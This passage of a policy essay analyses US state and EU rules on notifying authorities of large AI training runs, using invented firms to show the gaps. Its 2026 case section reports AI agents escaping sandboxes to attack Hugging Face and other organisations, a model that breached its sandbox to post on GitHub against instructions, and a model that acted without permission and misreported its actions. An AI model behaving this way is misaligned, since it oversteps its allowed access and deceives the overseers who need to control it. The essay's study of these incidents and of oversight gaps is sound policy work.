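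Some large runs fall outside these laws. New York's act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would not apply to a model that a company trained in Texas and used only in its Seattle office. The act also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and its definition of a person excludes government bodies. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This exception might cover contracts that require secrecy.

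### Audits in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes away.

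Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's commentary, describes this as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. For undisclosed development, it matters whether an auditor would check the list of models as well as the paperwork for each one.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal use, but not the separate sections on incident reports and disclosure statements. An auditor who checked Birch could take its list of two released models, confirm that both had proper risk assessments, and sign the report. The auditor would not find the hidden third model without asking how Birch knew the list was complete.

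Financial auditors routinely check whether a shop has recorded all its sales by starting from the stock that left the warehouse and looking for the matching invoices. An auditor in Illinois could similarly start from Birch's records of what its chips did. Suppose the two released models used 10^26 operations each and the hidden one used 3×10^26. At a third of an H100's maximum 8-bit speed, the released models together account for about 84 million chip-hours and the hidden one for about 126 million. Experiments might explain some of the extra hours, but a run that keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks looks quite different in those records from thousands of short tests.

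Birch keeps those records itself, but engineers create them automatically for everyday purposes, such as sharing chips between teams, and falsifying months of logs would require many people to cooperate. The act does not spell out such a test, but it requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may lead some of them to try it.

State officials may learn less than the auditor. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. When officials ask for access to the report, the company may still make the permitted redactions. If an auditor found Birch's hidden model, Birch might therefore redact the passage about it before any official read the report, although it would have to describe in general terms what it had redacted.

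### Finding Alder, Birch and Cedar

The New York and Illinois lists name companies, so they will be easier to match to known models than the federal filings, which were confidential. Anyone can take Epoch AI's list of public models, pick out those that probably used more than 10^26 operations, and check whether their developers appear on the state lists. If a well-known company is missing, a journalist can ask why, and the company may answer that its revenue is too low or that it used less compute than Epoch thinks. This check would miss a company without a public model.

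No comparable check exists for training runs. None of the three laws requires cloud providers to report their customers, and no state will have a list of runs to compare with the providers' invoices.

New York's Department of Financial Services also supervises banks and insurers, and it could act as a gatekeeper by encouraging them to buy AI services only from registered developers. That would put pressure on any large unregistered developer that wanted business customers. It would make no difference to Birch, which would be registered because of its released models, or to Alder, which is too small to have to register.

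The filings will contain little evidence. A disclosure statement does not list training dates or parent models, so it cannot contain the kinds of contradictions found in He Jiankui's registry entry. A quarterly summary might mention a model unknown to the public, but only if the company has chosen to disclose it to the state.

Cedar, the company that reported half its true compute, would not have to report a compute figure under the state laws, but its miscounting could do more damage there than under the federal proposal. Suppose Cedar's only large model used 1.6×10^26 operations and Cedar counts 8×10^25. It would conclude that it is not a frontier developer, so it would publish no framework, send no summaries and not register. The error would leave no record, whereas under a law with detailed filings it would leave a wrong number on a form.

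SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the act's definitions. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify, while revenue is easier, at least for listed companies. The department can only advise, and the legislature would have to change the definitions.

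An employee may be the most likely person to expose Birch, as with Volkswagen's engineers. California and Illinois protect "covered employees" who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer who ran Birch's training but had no safety role is not a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of the act. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

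Under the 2024 federal proposal, Birch's engineer would only have had to prove that the unreported run happened. Training a model in secret is legal in California, so there the engineer would have to show that the company had broken its own framework, withheld a summary, misled the public about catastrophic risk or put people in serious danger. To do that, the engineer would need to know much more than the fact that the run happened.

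### The first year in California

SB 53 requires no official report on its first year before 1 January 2027. From then on, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on disclosures by covered employees. Both reports must be anonymised and aggregated. Neither has to include the number of quarterly summaries the Office received or the number of developers that sent them, so the public may never learn whether a company has stopped sending them.

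Outsiders can't easily see enforcement either. Only the Attorney General can seek the act's penalties, through a civil lawsuit. A lawsuit would be public, but a letter asking a company to correct its framework might not be, so a count of court cases would probably understate the state's enforcement.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a November 2025 brief by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. It also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom's assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

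A year later, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a more favourable assessment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). They call SB 53 a critical first step and believe its combination of company disclosure and government checking can guide other states and Congress. But they consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They point out that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and that the act's narrow definition of an incident may exclude some such cases.

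Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are relevant to the report's recommendation to trust companies to design their own risk management, though they don't discredit the report.

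Singer and colleagues also ask California to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. SB 53's timing matters most for these systems, because a company would probably use one on its own research before selling it. During that period, the state's only regular information about the system would be the confidential summaries.

### Evidence about risk

Supporters can fairly object that these laws were never meant to find hidden developers. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to give the public and the government timely information about frontier AI without burdening smaller companies. The Carnegie report calls the problem an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state requires them to publish what they know and uses this to write better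 laws later.

*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the law's limited scope. It argues that requiring disclosure and incident reporting, but not approval before release, leaves companies room to experiment and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also presents the three laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

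The defence is persuasive against the complaint about Alder, because lawmakers can learn a great deal from the largest companies even if they miss a start-up. It is weaker against the complaint about Birch, because showing the public only some of the models can distort the evidence about risk.

Reports that cover only released models can mislead in the way published trials misled medicine, by leaving out unfavorable results. Suppose a developer trains five models in two years and finds that two of them are very good at attacking computer networks. It shelves those two and releases the other three, each with a transparency report. A reader of the reports would see three models without that ability and conclude that it is rare, when two of the five had it. Shelving the two models may well have been the responsible decision. But because the company neither released them nor used them internally,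 California would receive no transparency report or quarterly summary about them, and a lawmaker deciding whether to regulate cyber risks would know only about the other three.

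## Notification to the European Commission

Unlike the three American states, the European Union requires companies to tell a public authority about each very large model, usually before training ends. The duty comes from the AI Act, an EU law passed in 2024, and has applied since 2 August 2025. Companies notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, whose AI Office supervises them. The compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American one. The duty covers only models that a company puts on the EU market or intends to put there, so a company may never have to report a model it trains for its own use.

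### Which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act sets extra duties for companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently. A systemic risk is one that comes with the most advanced abilities and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

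The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that, under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Because compute is only evidence of capability, a company may try to rebut this presumption when it notifies the Commission.

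To contest its model's classification as posing systemic risk, a company has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with actual or forecast test scores. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model harmless. The company's duties continue while it waits for an answer. Even if the Commission accepts its case, the company must notify it again after any substantial change in the facts.

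### What a company counts and files

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and how the company estimated it. It does not ask when training starts, where the chips are, or whether the company used a teacher model, so a notification, like the state filings, would contain few details that could contradict one another.

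Companies may estimate compute from their chip usage or from the number of parameters and tokens, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They must add up the compute from all training stages. If a company generates private training data with another model, it must count the compute used to generate all of that data, including any it discards. Compute for safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a teacher model does not count.

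The rule on teachers leaves a large gap. A company could train a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP, use it to make a small model with 5×10^24 FLOP, and sell only the small one. The small model would need no notification, and the teacher might not either, because the company never put it on the market.

A company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it cannot find out or estimate the original's compute and the original carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3×10^24. A company that exceeds the limit must send its own notification.

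### When the two weeks begin

The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before they start pre-training. Suppose that Fir, another invented company, plans to pre-train a model for the European market on 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days from 1 April 2027. From 11 May, it will use 4,000 of the chips for 20 days of reinforcement learning. The Commission's own example uses 989 trillion operations per second as the peak speed of an H100. If the chips reach 35% of that speed in pre-training and 30% in reinforcement learning, the calculation is as follows:

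- Pre-training: 10,000 chips × 2,592,000 seconds × 9.89×10^14 × 0.35 = 9.0×10^24 FLOP.
- Reinforcement learning: 4,000 chips × 1,728,000 seconds × 9.89×10^14 × 0.30 = 2.1×10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.1×10^25, so Fir has to notify, although neither stage would reach the threshold by itself. The deadline depends on when Fir knows this.

| What Fir does | The two weeks begin | Notification due |
|---|---|---|
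| Estimates both stages on 8 March | 8 March | 22 March |
| Leaves the estimate until 31 March | 31 March | 14 April |
| Plans only pre-training, then decides on 10 May to add reinforcement learning | 10 May | 24 May |
| Adds reinforcement learning without recalculating, and passes 10^25 on 21 May | 21 May | 4 June |

In the first case, the Commission hears about the run ten days before it starts. In the second, it hears when pre-training is nearly half finished. The last case shows why the Act has two triggers. Fir can't delay the deadline by not doing the calculation, because the two weeks begin at the latest when the model passes the threshold.

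Fir and the Commission could still disagree about when the two weeks began. The Commission says in its guidelines that a company may have to notify once it can "reasonably foresee" that it is likely to pass the threshold. If Fir's board had approved the chips for both stages on 1 February, the Commission could argue that the two weeks began then, five weeks before anybody did the calculation. Fir could reply that nothing "becomes known" until somebody works it out. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The evidence of what Fir knew or could foresee, and when, would be in its emails and budgets.

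The 30% margin also allows some honest mistakes. If Fir had estimated 8×10^24, the true figure could have been 1.04×10^25 and the estimate would still have met the guidelines. Fir could then have started a run above the threshold without notifying the Commission, but it would have had to monitor its compute and notify when it saw that the total would pass 10^25.

At a third of its maximum speed, a site like Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 operations in about three hours. A company that estimated its compute the day before such a run could finish training well before the two-week deadline, although it would have trouble justifying its failure to notify the Commission "without delay".

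### Is 10^25 too low?

The lower threshold covers models that the American laws miss. According to the outside estimates and developers' figures given earlier, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1-405B were each trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the most capable models can stay below 10^26, a registry with that threshold will leave out some of the most important models.

A low threshold also makes it harder to avoid notification by undercounting compute. Cedar avoided California's law by counting 8×10^25 FLOP, half its true compute. That figure is still far above the EU threshold, so Cedar would have to notify the Commission, which would then have the false figure on file.

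The complaint that the threshold covers too much is partly justified, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and these keep improving. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP was among the best in 2023 and would be well behind now, but the presumption applies in both cases. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of that size would cost about $7 million, which many companies can afford. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and a company can rebut the presumption, though it bears the burden of proof.

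A threshold that covers too many models does little harm if it only triggers notification, which requires little more than a number and an explanation. In the EU, however, passing the threshold also brings duties to assess risks, report incidents and secure the model. A small company with an unremarkable model has to meet these duties or argue that its model should be exempt. Lawmakers could have set one threshold for notification and a higher one for the other duties. The Commission would still have been notified of a wide range of models, and most of the complaint about the threshold's breadth would have been resolved.

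### Models that nobody notified

If the Commission learns of an unnotified model with systemic risk, Article 52 lets it designate the model itself. The duties then apply from the day the model met the threshold, so a company cannot lawfully delay them by failing to notify. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, but the duties then begin only when it informs the company of the designation. For models that typically underlie AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or the ability to use tools can be decisive.

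All this depends on somebody noticing the model. Articles 51 and 52 do not require cloud providers to report their customers, so they give the Commission no independent record of training runs. The Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" about a particular model, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Outside experts could probably spot a powerful public model whose maker had not notified the Commission, but they would have little chance of spotting Birch's model, which only Birch's engineers have used.

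Those engineers could report it themselves. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an online tool that lets engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer write to the AI Office anonymously and answer its follow-up questions. The whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois acts protect only employees with safety roles. A separate channel lets companies that build products on another company's model complain about its developer, but they would not know about a model the developer had not released.

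Once the Commission suspects a problem, it can request information, evaluate the model, and require the company to reduce risks or take the model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. If Birch had a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine would be €600 million. With a one in ten chance of discovery, the expected fine could reach €60 million, compared with $100,000 in the earlier example of a $1 million fine. A start-up like Alder, which might have no revenue, could be fined up to €15 million, whereas California's penalty doesn't apply to it.

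Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. This would be a better basis for matching than New York's list, because it has an entry for each model instead of each company. Anyone could compare it with Epoch's list of large public models and ask about those that were missing. For now, an older model's absence would prove little, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. These include almost all of the 33 models that Epoch counted.

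### Enforcement so far

Companies that had trained, were training or were planning a large model for later release in the EU had to submit the first notifications by 16 August 2025, two weeks after the duty took effect. The Commission could not fine anyone during the first year. A brief search found no official count of notifications and no copy of the list, though the Commission may have published them. The search also found no designation, fine or other formal decision by early December 2026.

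The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information soon after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The other concerned model security, independent testing, and how companies monitor models after release. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP news report, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

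It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, at least for AI systems under the Office's authority, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. A request the Commission issues as a formal decision has more legal force.

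Mondaq's list of subjects doesn't include missing notifications. Mätzler reports, however, that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions, so the AI Office must have had some way to identify them. Notifications are an obvious source, but press releases would have been enough to identify the best-known developers. The Office could ask each of those developers for a list of all its training runs above 10^25 FLOP, including those for unreleased models. A false answer would expose the developer to a fine. The US survey of January 2024 similarly forced known developers to disclose, refuse or lie.

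The Office has about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, another AFP report, published by The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks this is far too few. Access to models has also been a problem. Boursorama reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos, an Anthropic model that the US government had largely kept from foreign users.

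### Models used only inside a company

The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the Act leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The early notification duty fits this definition only if the company already intends to release the model. Accordingly, the Commission's instructions for August 2025 address companies that trained or planned a model "with a view to" placing it on the market.

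Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally still counts as on the market if that use is "essential" to something the company supplies to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Suppose Birch never sells its third model, which it trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. If its engineers use the model only to research the next one, Birch seems to have no duty to notify. If Birch uses it to screen job applications from people in Europe, the model affects their rights and Birch should notify. If the engineers use it to write software for a product that Birch sells in Europe, the duty depends on whether that use is "essential" to the product. Birch could argue that it isn't, because its staff would have written the same code more slowly without the model.

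Birch might also use the model only internally for a year and then decide to sell it in Europe. It would then have to notify the Commission, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines specify when the two-week notice period would begin. The Commission might learn of the model only shortly before its release.

A company can also avoid the duty to notify by keeping a model out of the EU. If it sells the model to an American firm that builds it into a product for the EU market, the company is normally still responsible. But if the company has clearly ruled out use in the EU, responsibility passes to the American firm.

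Even a company that notifies may have unreleased models the Commission knows nothing about. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Birch could notify the run behind a model it sells, then use reinforcement learning to build a much more capable version for its own engineers. It apparently would not have to notify the Commission again, and the guidelines do not expressly require it to update the compute figure. Birch would have to assess the new version's risks, but its registry entry would look the same.

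Politicians and lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies before a model is released. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the Commission's view that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is a product law built around placing something on the market. The two positions are easier to reconcile when a company intends to sell the model in Europe, because the Commission can treat training as the first stage of the product's life. The critics' reading of the text is stronger for models that a company never intends to sell.

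Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied to the four members that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market. Even if the courts accept this, the model would not be in the registry beforehand, and the Commission could act only after the model had caused trouble outside the company.

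## How unreleased models came to light in 2026

In July 2026 an AI model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and datasets. Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The public learned of several other unreleased models during the year, mostly because their developers announced them. The dates give a rough idea of how long companies use such models before outsiders hear of them, and of how much a government could have learned from a confidential notice of the training run.

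OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published the training compute of these models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them passed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the 2024 federal proposal. Suppose, for comparison, that they all did and that the proposal's quarterly filing dates had applied in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which work through tasks on their own using software tools, in a sandbox that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. By late June, an internal research prototype was in these tests. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the attack that it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

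Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company about the attack that day, without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that an internal investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI admitted its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion.

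For five days the public knew that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and nobody had named their developer. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack, but OpenAI identified the agents as its own from its records. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release the prototype publicly and had deactivated it. Only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" had used it, for internal research, according to the technical report quoted by CyberScoop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the attack.

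The prototype was still in training after mid-May. If OpenAI had planned the run by 15 April, the government would have had notice about three months before the attack. If OpenAI had decided later, the notice would have been due on 15 July, two days after the intrusion ended. Either way, officials would have learned that OpenAI was training a model about as large as Sol, and they could have asked how the company protected the weights, but they would not have learned how the agents were likely to get out.

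People inside OpenAI had only part of that information. An internal team saw an agent reach the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI writes that in early July its incident response leaders did not see the significance of messages the agents were leaving for one another. An employee filling in a form about compute would have known little more than they did.

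A registry could have been more useful after 16 July. An official with a list of companies training large models could have asked each one whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That might have saved a few days, although anyone who follows the industry could have guessed most of the names.

### Who told the public

The table lists eight unreleased models in the order outsiders learned of them. Some entries may describe the same model, because OpenAI has not named most of them.

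| Model | Earliest known use in the company | When outsiders learned of it | Who told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model tried on the First Proof mathematics problems | Before 20 February | 20 February | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Before 20 May | 20 May | OpenAI |
| OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face attack | Late June | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (the developer) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
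| Anthropic's research test model | By 23 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before August | Start of August | OpenAI |
| Model behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | 1 September | 8 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model that got round network limits in training | By 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September | 28 September | The Wall Street Journal, confirmed by OpenAI |

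In seven of the eight cases, the developer itself identified the model, though in one of those seven a victim made an announcement before the developer did. In the eighth case, a newspaper was first to reveal the model. No public authority revealed any of the models.

Companies rarely say when staff started using a model, so the gap between use and disclosure can seldom be measured. The gap was a week for the mathematics model and at least about three and a half weeks for the Hugging Face prototype, which staff may have used before the date in the table.

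Developers disclosed unreleased models for different reasons, and OpenAI often did so to publish an achievement. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. At the start of August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as crediting the advances to an internal version of Astra, its "next major model".

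A week later, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that the same model had "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its own safety policy. It told Axios first, according to the site's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI explained its reasons in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The August warning rested on tests from the previous few days, so OpenAI could not have included it in a notice filed before training.

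According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and had failed to report accurately what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The company had also made its head of safety systems available to the Journal, so the disclosure was hardly against its will.

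A government notified of the training run could have known about GPT-6.1 Astra earlier, but it would not have known the test results. The state laws require OpenAI to publish a report only when it releases a model, so dropping the release also removed that duty. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company is still refining the underlying model, which may help shape later versions of GPT-6.

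### The long-horizon model and its clean test results

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A few outside mathematicians had checked the proof, so they knew about the result before the public did.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gave a less flattering account of the same model. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and had given staff limited, monitored access. The model then did things that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a monitoring system, and restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post.

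In one incident, staff told the model to post its results only on the workplace chat service Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then uploaded its work to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. Outsiders were using the unreleased model's work before OpenAI explained how it had got onto GitHub.

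The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department ask for the results of safety tests. If the department had asked before OpenAI's staff began using the model, the company could have honestly reported clean results, because its tests at the time missed the behaviour, and officials would have had good reason to feel reassured. The important facts came from internal use, which California's confidential quarterly summaries at least cover.

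The order of the two announcements also resembles publication bias in medicine. The public read about the proof in May and about the pause in July, after OpenAI had dealt with the problem. OpenAI dated neither the incidents nor the pause, so the May announcement may have come before the misbehaviour.

The July post also shows that a true statement about one model can tell readers little about a company's other models. OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. On the same day, its investigators concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were in a separate test without the new safeguards, so the statement could still be accurate.

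### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found that three of its models had each broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open.

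Two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, already had public names. Anthropic called the third "an internal research test model". It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not date the one involving the test model, so that model may have been in use for anywhere from days to months.

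Two of the three models were already known, so a notice of the training run would have revealed only that the third existed. The open connection was at a contractor, and neither company knew about it until the review. Officials could have found the problem only by asking how Anthropic tested its models and then checking the answer against the network itself.

Anthropic reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing. At least in Anthropic's case, disclosure began with one victim, Hugging Face, detecting an attack and saying so publicly. If Hugging Face had been as unaware as the two organisations Anthropic reached, Anthropic's test model might still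 be unknown.

### Models at work before training ends

Notification rules tend to treat training as coming before use. According to the dates in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company was using its mathematics model four days after it began training it.

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September it heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, and it set the model to work on the others. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. OpenAI had switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the work. It announced the result on 8 September, while it was still training the model.

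Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have heard about the run six weeks before it started if OpenAI had planned it by 15 July. If OpenAI had decided later, its filing would have been due on 15 October, five weeks after the public announcement. OpenAI's EU notice would have been due by 11 September if the company had intended to sell the model in Europe and had learned only on the first day of training that it would pass 10^25 FLOP.

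The public may have known about this run before it began. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that its "largest planned frontier RL [reinforcement learning] run" was on hold while it tested its safeguards. The dates suggest that this was the run behind the mathematics model, though OpenAI did not make the connection when it announced the proof. The post was a kind of voluntary prospective registration, but OpenAI gave no size or start date for the run, so nobody could confidently match it to a later model.

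A notice in July would not have helped anyone foresee what the model could do. OpenAI writes that the agents "surprised us" by resolving a related problem, which led it to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. In October it published a much larger set of results from the same model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

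The figure of 4,000 lets readers see how often the model failed, much as a trial registry lets doctors see unpublished trials. Mathematicians wanted more information. According to Constantin, a group that advised OpenAI on the release had asked AI companies in September to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and compute cost behind each result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published estimates of the compute but not the prompts, and had not disclosed the model's name. The group's requests concern how a company uses a model, which a notice of a training run does not cover.

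Use and training overlapped in one of the incidents. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model that was still in training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company disclosed the incident on 25 September. Quarterly filings are too infrequent to give warning within hours, and an official who knew of the run would have had no reason to expect trouble that day.

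### Seven descriptions, perhaps four models

OpenAI gave seven descriptions of unreleased models between February and September. Outsiders can't tell how many separate models these covered, but there were at least four. Fortune (2026) reports that the Hugging Face prototype was not Astra. OpenAI had deactivated the prototype by the end of July. GPT-6.1 Astra was a later version than Astra. OpenAI said the model that contacted the chatbot in September was different from GPT-6.1 Astra. The other three descriptions could each refer to one of these four models.

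A confidential registry could easily settle a question like this if every filing carried a fixed label for the model. It would help less if the law counted everything built on one large pre-training run as a single model, as the European Commission does. GPT-6.1 Astra may be a further-trained Astra, in which case the two could share one entry. The mathematics model might also share an entry with an earlier model, if the August run was reinforcement learning on an existing base. OpenAI could then have complied fully while officials knew of fewer models than could be identified from newspaper reports.

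### Developers nobody had heard of

No confirmed case of a wholly unknown frontier developer appears to have come to light in 2026. Every unreleased model in these cases belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which are among the best-known AI companies. There may well be no unknown developers, since a large run needs money, chips and experienced staff, which are hard to assemble quietly. But the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exist, because nearly all the information came from the developers themselves.

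These cases resemble a sample of clinical trials drawn from journals, in which almost every trial turned out to be registered. Both leave out work that nobody made public. A company that publishes proofs, sells models or has promised to report its safety tests will sooner or later mention its unreleased work, but a company that nobody knows about has no customers or promises of that kind, so it has less reason to.

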